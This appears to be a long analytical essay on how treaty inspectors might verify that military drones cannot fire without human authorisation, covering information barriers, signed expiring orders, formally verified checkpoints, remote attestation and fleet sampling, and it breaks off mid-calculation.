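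At another Russian certification in 2016, 64 experts from 22 countries checked the aircraft, tested the cameras and learned how the Russians processed the data, according to the aviation news site Ruaviation. The Russians had shared the results of about 300 flight and ground tests in advance. Learning how the data was processed is much less intrusive than reading the source code, but the visitors needed the code less because they could compare the pictures with bars of known width.

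Certification applied to the camera system and did not control what a state did with its images later. Teledyne Imaging, a camera company, mentions concern within the US Air Force that digital processing could sharpen images beyond the 30-centimetre limit. The observing and observed states processed the images together, which made it hard for either to falsify them, but a state could still take its copy home and run other software on it. Inspectors could not monitor every computer that might be used to open the files.

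In 2018 Russia presented a new aircraft, the Tu-214ON, for certification. Shephard Media's *Russia begins Tu-214ON certification* (2018) reports that the first stage, in May, covered the aircraft's design, its digital equipment and the components for processing images on the ground. In September, 72 experts from 23 states spent ten days at Kubinka airfield near Moscow for the final stage, according to TASS. Certification had to be unanimous, and the American delegation blocked it by being the only one not to sign the certificate.

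The refusal was odd because members had already approved the same camera for two other Russian aircraft. *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* (Reif, 2018) reports that a State Department official told senators the government had needed to consult more technical experts. On 19 September, eight days after refusing, the United States said it would approve the aircraft. It never publicly identified a technical fault, so the dispute shows that a government can delay certification without proving anything wrong with the equipment. The dispute is weak evidence that the inspection method had failed.

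Larger disputes did more damage to the treaty. Members made none of their routine observation flights in 2018 because Georgia would not accept an annual plan that included a Russian flight over its territory. According to the reference article *Treaty on Open Skies*, President Trump announced in May 2020 that the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russian violations. The United States left that November, and Russia left in December 2021. The treaty remained in force for the other members, but it had lost most of its purpose because NATO states had already agreed not to fly over each other.

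### Could a barrier examine a drone?

The plutonium detectors and the Open Skies cameras were measuring instruments, and their owners expected foreigners to examine them. The secrets were in the warheads or on the ground below the aircraft. A combat drone is itself secret, so it corresponds to the warhead rather than the detector. Inspectors would need a separate instrument that both sides could examine, which would check the drone's software and show them only the result both sides had agreed to reveal.

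Plutonium is easier to examine than software because it emits the same gamma rays whether or not inspectors are present. A fallback rule can be spread across stored values, program code and a trained model, and no detector outside the casing can read it, so the information barrier would have to connect to the drone's memory.

The barrier could read a single setting and show a green light if the value was "return". This would keep the rest of the code secret, but that code might determine when the setting applied. A more useful barrier would adapt the template method. Inspectors would choose one drone as a reference, and the barrier would compare the full memory of other drones with the reference drone's memory. This is easier in one respect than comparing warheads, because copies of a program should match exactly, while warheads vary slightly with age and manufacture. The barrier could store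 a hash of the reference software instead of the software itself.

The drone's own processor could not be used to read the memory, since it might supply a clean copy. The barrier would have to read the memory chips directly, including those in the radio and the recognition computer, and the owner would probably have to design the drone with connectors for this. The barrier would also have to skip data that properly differ between drones, such as serial numbers and compass calibration, and an owner who wanted to cheat could hide a fallback setting there. A 6502 would be too slow. Even at ten clock cycles per byte, it would need almost three hours to read a gigabyte and far longer to compute a hash.

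Matching a drone to a reference drone would show that the two were alike, but not that either complied with the rule. Kütt and Glaser suggest taking the reference warhead at random from a delivery system, which works because a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fake warheads. A drone taken from a front-line unit would be real, but it might still search for targets when its link failed.

The inspectors would therefore need a second machine to test the reference drone. In a sealed room, this machine could feed the drone's computers simulated camera pictures, positions and radio signals, cut the simulated link, and record any signal to release a weapon. Langner and colleagues had a similar idea, a device that imitated a radiation detector so that inspectors could test the electronics without relying on the host's samples. If each run took ten minutes, 20 such machines could complete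 2,995 runs in about 25 hours. If the drone broke the rule in none of them, the result would support a failure rate below 0.1% under the simulated conditions.

The host would object to inspectors seeing a separate result for every run. Some runs would test whether the drone stayed on the truck that an operator had picked, and an enemy could learn from a few thousand such results which smoke or camouflage defeats it. The machine could instead give one answer for the whole series, "yes" if no run broke the rule and "no" otherwise. That would reveal very little, but after a "no" the inspectors could not tell a forbidden fallback from a faulty cable. The engineers who built the plutonium prototypes had the same problem with secure mode.

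Using the two machines together would make cheating harder than test flights alone would. An army could no longer load compliant software for the test and leave different software on its other inspected drones, because the comparison would expose the difference. It would have to write software that detected the test, as Volkswagen did, and install it on every drone. A defector could reveal that code, or an enemy could find it in a captured drone.

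An information barrier could, in principle, give a useful answer without showing the code, but building one would take a long time. The plutonium machine was designed to answer only three questions, yet more than a decade passed between the start of the Trilateral Initiative and the demonstrations of the later prototype. Mayhew concludes that technical work has to start before governments are ready to sign, because political interest may run out before the work is finished.

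Even with a perfect barrier, inspectors could verify the drones only as they were on the day of the inspection. Under the Trilateral Initiative, the plutonium would have stayed under IAEA monitoring indefinitely, and Open Skies members could inspect a visiting aircraft before each flight. Drones, however, would return to an army that keeps updating their software. Seals on the memory could reveal those changes, but the army would have to call the inspectors back after every update, which is hard to imagine during a war. The army might accept seals more readily if they covered only the parts that release weapons and left it free to update everything else.

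## A proposal to inspect only the parts of a drone that release weapons

Mittelsteadt based his 2021 proposal for inspecting military machines on the idea that an army might show a rival the circuit that fires a weapon, even if it would never show its autopilot. He wanted an inspector to be able to find out whether a drone contains AI and, if so, which functions the AI can command, especially the use of force.

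### Open zones and closed zones

Mittelsteadt named three obstacles that had led others to dismiss such inspections. The first is complexity, because even specialists cannot read the parts of the software produced by machine learning. The second is invisibility, since AI leaves no outward mark and needs no standard set of parts. The third is secrecy, as governments are reluctant to say which of their systems use AI, let alone open them to inspection.

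A drone is a collection of subsystems for sensing, communicating, navigating, targeting and firing, with an operating system to coordinate them. Mittelsteadt traced much of the difficulty of verification to treating all of this as a single block. An inspector would then have to read all the software, because any part of it might hide a program that controls the gun, and no army is likely to allow that. He compared a drone to an iPhone. Apple would be far more willing to show an inspector the code of its torch app than the code of the phone's operating system.

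He therefore divides the drone into two kinds of zone. A *quarantine zone* stays closed, and the inspector assumes that AI controls everything in it. A *verification zone* is open, so the inspector can read its code, examine its hardware and trace where its instructions come from. An instruction from a quarantine zone may have come from an AI, so the inspector cannot certify that a human controls anything it triggers.

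The proposal relies mainly on the assumption about closed zones, which means an inspector only has to check whether the autopilot can operate the trigger. The inspector doesn't have to understand the autopilot or find out whether it contains AI.

In Mittelsteadt's example, states want to confirm that a drone cannot use force without a person's involvement. They open the weapon-deployment subsystem to inspection as a verification zone and keep others, such as fuel management, closed. The inspector checks the weapon subsystem for AI and traces each of its inputs to the source. The drone passes if the order to fire can come only from an open zone without AI, and fails if it can come from a closed zone.

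The owner can separate two zones by leaving out the wires between them. Where the zones have to communicate, Mittelsteadt proposes a *verification checkpoint*, a short program that lets through only certain instructions from certain sources. One version would accept commands only from a human. Another, which he calls a centaur checkpoint, might let a navigation AI send target coordinates to the weapon but block any command to fire. Sending every instruction through the checkpoint may slow the drone down, but it gives the inspector a single small program to read.

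Mittelsteadt admitted that existing drones would be hard to divide up this way and expected states to make the change gradually, as they built new ones. His precedent was the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States joined in 1997 and was still carrying out in 2021. That shows a treaty can survive decades of technical work. But the United States had already decided it no longer wanted chemical weapons, and armies have made no such decision about software that picks targets.

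### Looking for AI chips

Mittelsteadt also proposed a method that does not require reading code. An inspector could open the weapon subsystem and look for chips designed to run AI, which do many simple multiplications at once and have memory close by. If the subsystem has no such chip and no connection to one elsewhere, AI probably does not control it. He called this method blunt and best used as a first pass to decide which systems need a closer look.

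The method depends on AI needing special chips. Mittelsteadt cited an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that within five years 70% of the chips in AI systems would be ASICs, chips built for one kind of task. He concluded that inspectors would soon be able to use chips to identify most machines with AI on board.

Those five years have passed, but it is unclear whether ASICs reached 70%, and there seems to be no public count for military drones. The broader expectation has held up poorly in one respect, because many ordinary chips for phones, cameras and small robots now combine a general-purpose processor, a graphics unit and an AI accelerator, so an inspector who finds one learns little about what the drone does.

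Finding no AI chip is more informative than finding one, but it is weaker evidence on small drones, where Mittelsteadt warned that an ordinary processor might be enough. He expected large drones to need faster chips, which is still plausible, but an AI chip in a large surveillance aircraft would not be surprising. Chip inspection therefore works best on the weapon subsystem alone, where a powerful processor of any kind would be hard to explain.

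### An order that expires

Mittelsteadt does not discuss what a drone should do when its radio link fails. The design below extends his checkpoint to that case. It is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose the release circuit accepts only an order that names a target and expires 30 seconds after a human signs it. If the operator signed the last order 10 seconds before the link failed, the drone can still fire for 20 seconds, but after that it cannot fire, whatever the autopilot does.

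The signature is a digital one, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. An engagement would go like this:

1. The checkpoint sends a random number to the operator's console and starts a timer.
2. The operator picks out a vehicle on the screen and confirms the attack. The console signs a message containing the vehicle's position and the random number.
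3. The checkpoint tests the signature with the public key stored on the drone. The random number stops anyone from recording an old order and playing it back.
4. The checkpoint unlocks the release circuit until the timer reaches 30 seconds, unless a new order arrives first.

The timer starts a moment before the operator signs, so a delay on the radio can only shorten the time left. It also means that the drone does not need satellite navigation to know when an order has expired. The checkpoint allows release only if

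*s* = 1, *t* < 30 and *d* ≤ *R*

where *s* is 1 for a valid signature, *t* is the number of seconds on the timer, *d* is the distance between the point the drone is aiming at and the position in the order, and *R* is a radius that the treaty sets.

With expiring orders, an inspector can ignore the flight modes and timeouts that make the PX4 autopilot's response to link loss hard to predict. Even if the owner set the autopilot to "search and attack", the drone could keep searching but could not fire once its orders had expired.

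Unlike a relay in the firing circuit, the timer gives an attack already under way some time to finish. If the operator renews the order every five seconds, between 25 and 30 seconds remain on the timer when jamming starts. A person has to renew the order, for example by holding down a switch. If the console renews orders by itself, the signature shows only that the console was on.

An inspector would read the checkpoint's code, compare its public key with the one that the consoles use, and trace the wiring to confirm that nothing else can reach the release circuit. The inspector could then test the checkpoint on a bench by sending it unsigned, expired and altered orders, and use a stopwatch to time how long a valid order lasts. The inspector could do all of this without access to the fallback program.

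### Getting round the checkpoint

An owner could defeat the purpose of the design by issuing an order that lasts for hours, so a treaty would have to cap how long an order can last. States would disagree about the cap.

| Order expires after | Distance a drone covers at 100 km/h | Distance a target vehicle covers at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.8 km | 0.4 km |
| 5 minutes | 8.3 km | 4.2 km |
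| 1 hour | 100 km | 50 km |

With a 30-second limit, a jammer can defeat the attack by cutting the link while the drone is more than about 830 metres from the target, because the order expires before the drone arrives. An army facing stronger jammers would want a limit of five minutes. But a vehicle can travel more than four kilometres in that time, so an order that allows for this movement cannot identify a single vehicle by its position. Even after 30 seconds, the vehicle could be anywhere in a circle of about half a square kilometre, which might contain dozens of other vehicles if the road is busy.

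Negotiators could set different limits for different targets. A bridge doesn't move, so an order to attack it could remain valid for an hour, with a radius of a few metres. An order to attack a moving vehicle would need to expire quickly. The checkpoint can enforce these limits with one more comparison, but it relies on the owner's description of what is at the coordinates.

A broad order such as "any tank in this valley" poses a similar problem, because a human would sign it but the drone would choose the target. A treaty could rule out such orders by requiring a format with room for only one position and one radius. But an operator could still approve 200 vehicles in ten minutes because a program had highlighted them. Each order would specify a target and carry a valid signature, with very little human judgement behind it.

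The signature also doesn't show whether a person used the secret key, and no inspection of the drone can remove this weakness. If the owner copied the key into the autopilot, the drone could sign its own orders and the checkpoint would accept every one. The console would therefore have to be a verification zone as well, with the key in a chip that never releases it. Armies also need to replace keys when the enemy captures a console, so inspectors would have to allow new keys without knowing where every copy is.

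*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a partial safeguard. Designated officers must approve certain engagements, so that one compromised component cannot authorise force. The device itself also holds approved limits and blocks any manoeuvre outside them, with or without a live link. But the paper's example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and lethal weapons are left to a later paper. The drone's limits come from a mission plan approved before launch. If an armed drone's plan stayed valid for the whole flight, it would raise the same difficulty as an order with a long expiry time.

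The value of *d* is another gap. The checkpoint needs data on where the drone is aiming, which comes from the camera, navigation system and recognition model, all of which the owner wants to keep closed. Mittelsteadt's centaur checkpoint deliberately accepts target data from such a source. If the recognition model switches to the wrong truck, it may still report that it is tracking the right one, and the checkpoint will allow the shot.

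A second position sensor inside the open zone would catch large errors, such as an attack two kilometres away, but it would not distinguish between two trucks 50 metres apart. The design therefore guarantees that the drone cannot release a weapon after 30 seconds, but limits less reliably where it can release one before then.

One-way attack drones fit the design worst. They release nothing, because the drone itself is the munition and attacks by steering into its target. Putting the steering behind a checkpoint would mean opening the autopilot to inspectors, which is what the army wanted to avoid. The checkpoint could instead go in front of the detonator, so that the charge can explode only while an order is valid. A drone whose order has expired could still hit something, but it would do much less damage.

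Armies would have reasons to dislike this proposal. Expired drones would leave live charges behind and give the enemy intact electronics to study. A checkpoint would also add cost and another possible fault to a cheap weapon. On a simple drone, the detonator may be little more than a battery and a contact switch, and a soldier could wire past the checkpoint in minutes. Nor would the checkpoint stop drones that bring down other drones by ramming them, since they need no explosive.

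### Small components that withstood attack

Engineers trying to protect aircraft from hackers have already built something close to the checkpoint. In 2013 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, hired a team of professional hackers to attack the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that the hackers got far enough to be able to crash the helicopter or divert it anywhere.

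DARPA's HACMS programme then rebuilt the software around seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines of code. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which parts of the memory each program can use. Researchers had formally verified seL4 with a computer-checked proof. A further proof showed that no program running on seL4 can alter another's data without permission.

The programme's test quadcopter has one computer for the mission and another for flying. On the mission computer, all messages to the flight computer pass through one small component, which forwards only commands that carry the ground station's cryptographic authentication. The camera and its software run in a sealed-off section with no other route to the flight computer. In Mittelsteadt's terms, the camera is in a quarantine zone and the small component is the checkpoint.

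Boeing's own engineers did most of the similar work on the helicopter. They first ran the old mission software unchanged on seL4, then split it into isolated parts, and finally rewrote the critical ones. This is relevant to Mittelsteadt's worry about existing drones because it shows that engineers can split up the software of at least one aircraft that wasn't designed for it.

DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the hackers then had six weeks to attack the new version. When they failed, DARPA gave them control of the camera's section, and they could not break out of it. They failed again with the helicopter in the air and test pilots on board. Klein and colleagues point out that the hackers had all the code and documentation. That is encouraging for an army that worries about showing a checkpoint to foreigners, because a rival that had read the code would know no more than these hackers did.

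Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, explains that the proofs cover the kernel only on a single processor core and assume that the hardware works correctly. The version of seL4 that controls how much processor time each program gets is still unverified, with a proof expected in 2027. Since an order's expiry depends on a timer, a cautious designer might put the timer in a separate circuit.

According to the developers' page on the seL4 proofs, nobody has found the verified code departing from its specification in more than 15 years, though people have found defects in unverified parts of the kernel.

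Verifying a checkpoint should take much less work than verifying a kernel. The original kernel proof took 11 person-years for 8,500 lines of code. Heiser says that the effort grows with the square of the size of the specification, and that automated tools seem able to handle simple components of under 500 lines. If the specification shrinks in proportion to the code, a 500-line component needs about 1/289 of the effort, or two weeks of one person's time. That estimate is surely too optimistic, and code for checking signatures may well be longer than 500 lines, but the work would still be far less than for a kernel.

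Aircraft engineers use a related method called run-time assurance. A simple supervisory system monitors a pilot or a complicated control program and intervenes only when the aircraft is about to break a safety limit. For example, the F-16 fighter's ground-avoidance system levels the wings and pulls the aircraft up if it predicts a crash.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a newer version on a modified F-16. Their supervisor keeps calculating whether a backup manoeuvre could still bring the aircraft to safety. It then sets how far to override the pilot, on a scale from 0 (the pilot has full control) to 1 (the manoeuvre takes over completely). In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the supervisor always kept the aircraft within its limits on altitude, acceleration and area, even when pilots deliberately tried to break them.

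The supervisor did not need information about the pilot's intentions, just as a checkpoint would not need information about how an autopilot works. But the limits it enforced were on quantities that instruments can measure. A similar supervisor could keep a drone inside an agreed area, unless jamming cut off its position data. It could not check whether the truck in the picture is the one the operator chose, because no instrument measures that.

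Someone must also confirm that the program running on the supervisor matches the rule on paper. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, built a tool that does this for small monitoring programs that NASA uses on experimental drones and rovers. An engineer writes the condition in a compact language, another program translates it into ordinary code, and the tool proves that both versions always give the same result. The tool took just under a year to build and exposed several errors in the translator, including one that made the translated code treat the sign of zero as positive.

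Scott and colleagues separate whether the checkpoint correctly enforces a condition from whether the condition is the right one. For a treaty, a proof could show that the checkpoint enforces "*t* < 30", but not that 30 seconds is short enough or that a person holds the key.

HACMS also defended an aircraft's owner against outsiders, whereas an arms inspector has to guard against the owner. An owner can load a different kernel, or add a permitted channel from the autopilot to the weapon, which seL4 will then allow. Even when the attacker is an outsider, a valid signature doesn't show that a command is safe. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) extends the HACMS approach because an attacker who controls the ground station can send harmful commands that the drone accepts as genuine.

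### What an army gives away

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, are sceptical that states could verify military software. Their *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) argues that inspectors would need access to a weapon's internal systems, which may let a rival find weaknesses to exploit. Even if governments agree to such intrusive inspections, Scharre and Lamberth expect them to remain a weak solution unless states can deal with software updates after the inspectors leave.

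Mittelsteadt had already answered the first point. States would know which subsystems would be open, so they could keep their best technology out of them and seek an advantage elsewhere. He accepted that openness would bring some risk of cyberattack, but argued that arms control always requires some sacrifice, which a government might willingly make for more security overall. He also wanted rival states to research the designs together, so that none had to trust a checkpoint invented by the other side alone.

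This works well for the checkpoint itself, whose code need not contain any secrets except keys, but less well for the rest of the drone. To confirm that no hidden wire bypasses the checkpoint, an inspector has to follow the wiring through the casing and will see the radio, antennas and sensors along the way. Mittelsteadt assumed that the naked eye would learn little from the hardware, but he advised governments to check with their engineers. If a small drone has all its electronics on two or three boards, it may be impossible to show the weapon circuit without showing the rest.

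Reading code has also become more useful to an attacker since 2021. In an abstract for the 2026 seL4 summit, Alistair Woodman of the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation writes that AI analysis of code went from producing annoying rubbish in early 2025 to finding critical vulnerabilities a year later (seL4, 2026). A short, formally verified checkpoint should survive that kind of scrutiny, but ordinary weapon-control software that an army disclosed without rewriting might not.

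The most damaging disclosure would be the rule itself. If a treaty requires orders to attack vehicles to expire after 30 seconds, every opponent knows how far out to start jamming. Protecting the code can't keep the limit secret, because it has to be public for anyone to check it. A state might still accept the limit for drones that rarely face jamming, or if its rivals' drones were bound by the same one.

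Scharre and Lamberth suggest avoiding software inspection. States worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, regardless of their intelligence, as Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missile. An inspector could check such a ban by looking at the drones. But small attack drones have become too useful for armies to give up, so inspecting their insides is worth considering despite its problems.

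Software can be updated after an inspection. CNAS mentions continuous monitoring as a way to detect this but warns that it could backfire, because an innocent update on the eve of a war might set off an alert and convince the other side that the treaty had collapsed. The alternative is to put the rule in hardware that nobody can rewrite. This suits a checkpoint better than an autopilot, because the checkpoint's program compares a signature, a timer and a distance, and could stay the same for years.

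A technician can replace a fixed chip even though it cannot be reprogrammed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) studies chips that enforce agreed rules. Its open questions about drones include how to build such a chip into a weapon so that the owner could not easily swap it for an unrestricted one in wartime, and how other states could confirm this without learning too much about the surrounding components.

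## Remote attestation: making a machine prove which software it runs

An owner can change a drone's software after it passes inspection. Mittelsteadt therefore also looked for ways to keep checking the drone afterward, and one of his main tools was the hash.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Mittelsteadt ran the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis through it and got one such string. The same file always gives the same hash. Nobody can work back from the hash to the file, and nobody has a practical way of finding two files with the same hash. An inspector can therefore record the hash of a drone's program and check later whether the program is still the same, without keeping a copy of the code.

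Mittelsteadt suggested fitting the drone with a device that would occasionally hash the drone's code and broadcast the result to an observer. If the device sent only the hash, an army could record one broadcast, change the software and replay the recording. Remote attestation prevents this by requiring a reply that nobody could have recorded in advance.

### A signed reply to a random number

Companies already use remote attestation for ordinary computers. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, set out a general design for it and give the example of a bank whose system refuses to deal with any machine that is not in a known good state. The machine needs a protected chip, or a protected part of its main processor, with a secret key that the rest of its software cannot read. For a drone, the procedure would go like this:

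1. The two states agree on the hashes of the approved program, settings and target-recognition model.
2. The inspecting state sends the drone a long random number that it has never used before.
3. The protected chip hashes what is in the drone's memory, adds the random number and signs the result with its secret key.
4. The drone sends back the signed report.
5. The inspecting state checks the signature and the random number, then compares the hashes with the approved ones.

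The report can be written as

*R* = Sign(*n*, *H*(program), *H*(settings), *H*(model))

where *n* is the random number and *H* is the hash function. An old recording fails because it contains a different *n*. If the owner changes the settings, the second hash changes, and nobody can forge the report without the key.

A malicious program might try to give the chip a clean copy of the files to hash. Birkholz and colleagues describe a defence used at startup. Code in read-only memory hashes the next program before running it, and that program hashes the operating system before running it. Each layer's hash is therefore recorded before that layer can run and supply a false copy of itself.

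This establishes what the drone loaded at start-up, but someone could change a setting a minute later. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) examines this problem for road vehicles, using real security hardware connected to a simulation, and finds that the interval between checks mattered about as much as the delay in making a decision. An operator can shorten the interval without changing the hardware.

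More frequent checks cannot fully verify a fallback setting, however, because the random number has to reach the drone by radio and the setting takes effect only after the radio link is lost. The approved program could prevent later changes by locking the settings from the last check until the drone lands. Because the program is hashed too, the owner could not remove the lock without changing the report.

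### Why the settings need their own hash

An autopilot like PX4 runs the same program whether its stored fallback is "return" or something else. An attestation report that covered only the program would be correct but would omit the setting the treaty covers. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that lethal autonomy might be "just a setting" on a weapon that is otherwise remotely operated. There may already be a case of this. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), a report published in June describes a test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 in which Ukrainian drones switched to "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. The account is unconfirmed. If it is right and the mode was a stored setting, the program's hash would have been the same before and after the switch.

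Hashing the settings is technically easy. MAVLink, the messaging protocol that ground stations use with PX4 and similar autopilots, allows a drone to export all its parameters as a single file. PX4 already computes a hash of its parameters, but according to MAVLink's documentation it uses CRC32, a checksum suited to catching accidental errors. Someone who can alter four bytes elsewhere in a file can give it any CRC32 value, so a treaty would need a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256.

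Negotiators would also have to leave out of the hash any data that should differ between drones, such as compass calibration. They could do this by hashing only a short list of parameters that affect the response to link loss. For PX4, the list would include the chosen action, the flight modes exempt from it and the timeout. Someone would still have to confirm, by reading the approved program or testing it thoroughly, that no other parameter could change the response.

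A short list is easy to guess, though. PX4 has six possible actions for a lost data link. If the timeout can be any whole number from 1 to 300 seconds, there are 1,800 combinations, and a laptop could hash them all almost instantly to see which one matched. An enemy would then know how long to jam the drone before it turned for home. The owner could prevent this by adding the same long secret number to every drone's list. The inspecting state could still confirm that each drone matched an approved reference drone, without learning the timeout.

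### Recording how a mission ran

Matching hashes show which files a drone carried, but not what it did with them. A hacker can sometimes make a program run its instructions in the wrong order without altering any file. A fault can also make an approved program follow an execution path that nobody intended. Computer scientists have therefore extended attestation to cover how software runs.

*Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) describes a design for proof of execution, which is signed evidence that a particular function ran correctly and produced a particular output. On a drone, the function could be the one that handles link loss and the output "return". Earlier designs had to stop all other software while the function ran, which would be dangerous in an aircraft that constantly adjusts its motors. The new design lets the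 operating system interrupt the function, checks for interference and reports how long each interruption lasted. The prototype runs on a small, low-power processor with FreeRTOS, a common operating system for such devices, and the researchers describe the extra load as modest.

*ARI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is designed to record an entire mission, like an aircraft's flight recorder. For ArduCopter, an open-source drone autopilot, a complete record would have to include more than 3.1 million events a second, mostly points where the program chooses what to run next. Recording them with existing methods added 522% to the running time, enough to stop the drone from flying. ARI divides the software into compartments. It records every choice inside the compartments that someone has marked as critical, but elsewhere it mainly records movements between compartments.

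They tested ARI on ArduCopter, a rover and three smaller devices, including a syringe pump. The results for simulated one-hour ArduCopter missions depended on how they divided the software and which part they marked as critical:

| Software divided by | Critical part | Added running time | Time to check one hour of flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Fail-safe | 13.9% | 1.4 minutes |
| Controller | Attitude control | 17.2% | 10.4 minutes |
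| Peripheral | Fail-safe | 6.7% | 1.2 minutes |
| Peripheral | Attitude control | 10.7% | 8.9 minutes |

The fail-safe rows matter most here because an autopilot's response to a lost link is normally part of its fail-safe code. The researchers also flew a real quadcopter with the most demanding of the four arrangements. Its 22 timed tasks took between 4% and 30% longer, but each task's average time stayed within its limit. In another test, they simulated jamming that blocked three of four satellite-navigation messages, and ARI's record showed the navigation code starting at irregular times.

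*ARTO* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) later made this kind of protection faster by having the drone run a quick check on itself during the mission and leaving a fuller one to a remote computer. On autopilots for robotic vehicles, the added running time stayed within real-time limits, and operations ran faster than with earlier methods.

These results suggest that the computing load would not rule out mission attestation on a drone. Using it between rival states is harder. Wang and colleagues check a record by replaying it through the program's machine code, so the inspecting state would need the code that hashing was supposed to keep secret. An information barrier could do the replay, but both states would then have to trust a much more complicated machine than one that compares hashes.

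Such a record also reveals little about target recognition. A typical recognition model runs the same instructions on every image, and only the numbers change. The record could therefore show that the drone ran its recogniser after link loss, but not that the recogniser had switched from the chosen truck to another one. ARI can also log selected values, but if the recogniser misidentified the target, the log would contain the same error.

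### Listening to the electronics

Mittelsteadt's other idea for continuous checking needs no access to the drone's memory. Computers emit electromagnetic radiation, known as Van Eck radiation, as they run code. A sensor fixed to the drone would learn the patterns produced by the approved software and alert inspectors when it detected an unfamiliar one. It could not reconstruct the program, because a drone runs many tasks at once and their emissions mix. Mittelsteadt considered this an advantage because it would keep the owner's code secret.

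Mittelsteadt cited research funded by DARPA that detected malware more than 99% of the time by measuring emissions from a device's circuits. An arms inspector would also need to know how often the sensor raised false alarms. If each drone produced one false alarm per 100 hours, 1,000 drones in the air would produce ten an hour. Mittelsteadt warned that emissions change as circuits age, and that power lines or jamming equipment may disturb the readings. The sensor might therefore be least reliable under jamming, when the fallback setting matters.

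Emission monitoring is also poorly suited to checking settings. Malware makes a processor run unfamiliar code, but switching the fallback from "return" to "search and attack" changes only one stored number. The emissions would stay much the same until the link failed and the program acted on that number. Even then, if the drone legally used target recognition while its link worked, its emissions would match patterns the sensor had already recorded. The method would be more useful for a class of drones that a state had promised to keep free of recognition software.

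### The inspected state owns the hardware

Much commercial attestation protects customers who rent computing power in someone else's data centre. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains one widely used version, which assumes that the software managing the server is hostile but that whoever physically holds the server will not attack the chip. Using it on a drone would mean trusting the state under inspection. *TEE Anchor* (2026) recounts how researchers with physical access defeated leading commercial schemes in 2025. Guards at a data centre make such attacks harder, but the state under inspection would control the guards around its own drones.

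One answer is for rival states to make the hardware together. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, considers joint design and a device with two security chips, one from each bloc. The device would lock if the chips gave different outputs, so neither bloc could cheat through its own chip alone. Both blocs would still have to trust the casing that protects the comparison, and Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several casings made by different blocs. This may be affordable for a data centre full of expensive chips, but it makes little sense for a cheap attack drone.

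Asad and colleagues also point out that attestation identifies the code a machine has loaded but does not show that the code is correct. Even with perfect hardware, the states would have to test a reference drone, as they would with an information barrier.

The owner could also cheat by adding an undeclared computer. Birkholz and colleagues discuss machines made of several units, such as a large router, in which each unit must provide its own evidence and a lead unit passes it all on. A drone may have separate processors for flight, radio and target recognition. An inspecting state could receive valid reports from all three and not know about a fourth, because an undeclared processor sends no report. The hidden processor could take over the controls after the drone lost its link, while the approved ones kept sending valid reports.

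To rule out a hidden computer, inspectors would have to open the drone, trace its wiring and then seal it. If every order to fire had to pass through a small attested checkpoint, they could concentrate on the wires leading to the weapon. A hidden computer could then still steer the drone but could not fire the weapon.

Much of the recent work on verifying AI agreements concerns data centres, which stay in one place and have room for extra equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification, including security features in the chips, taps on the cables between them and sensors that measure power use. Owners could retrofit some of the external devices to chips that are not secure enough to attest for themselves. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) adds that physical inspections can often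 substitute for ideal technology that does not yet exist. Inspectors have fewer options with a small drone, which can carry little extra weight and cannot be visited in flight.

Aarne and Petrie discuss drones, including the possibility that states might want to prove that theirs require a human in the loop. They acknowledge that an owner could stop verification and break its commitment at any moment, but they think the arrangement could still be stable if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind.

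However, it would be hard to tell when an owner had stopped complying, because a drone that sends no report may have been altered, or it may just be switched off in a crate, out of range, jammed or shot down. Most single-use attack drones stop reporting permanently on their first mission.

### Updates during a war

Even an army that intends to comply will keep changing its software. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armed conflict and arms control, describes an arms race between drones and the countermeasures against them. An army that faces a new kind of jamming will want to update its drones' software within days. The updated program has a new hash, so every drone that runs it fails attestation until both states have approved it.

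The inspecting state cannot tell from the hash what changed, because hash functions are designed so that even the smallest change to a file produces a completely different hash. Correcting a spelling mistake in a menu changes the hash as thoroughly as adding a hunting mode, so the state would have to examine both.

Suppose that each new software version has to pass the 25-hour series of sealed-room tests on a reference drone. One type of drone with a new version every two weeks would need 650 hours of testing a year. An army with 40 types would need 26,000 hours, or about three such rooms running day and night. That much testing is feasible, but the army would have to wait for foreign approval before correcting a fault that was making its drones crash.

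A 72-hour grace period would let the army use new software before anyone had approved it, but the army could also legally load a hunting mode during that time. Alternatively, the army could register the hash of each version when loading it and keep a copy for inspectors to test later. This would not prevent a breach, but it would stop the army from later passing off a compliant program as the one it had registered. The states could also limit attestation to the code that controls weapon release, which should rarely need updating.

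### Sampling a declared fleet

Inspectors do not have to check every drone. Suppose that a state declares 1,000 drones and has altered 50 of them. If inspectors check 60 at random, the chance that they miss all the altered ones is

C(950, 60) / C(1000, 60) ≈ 0.04

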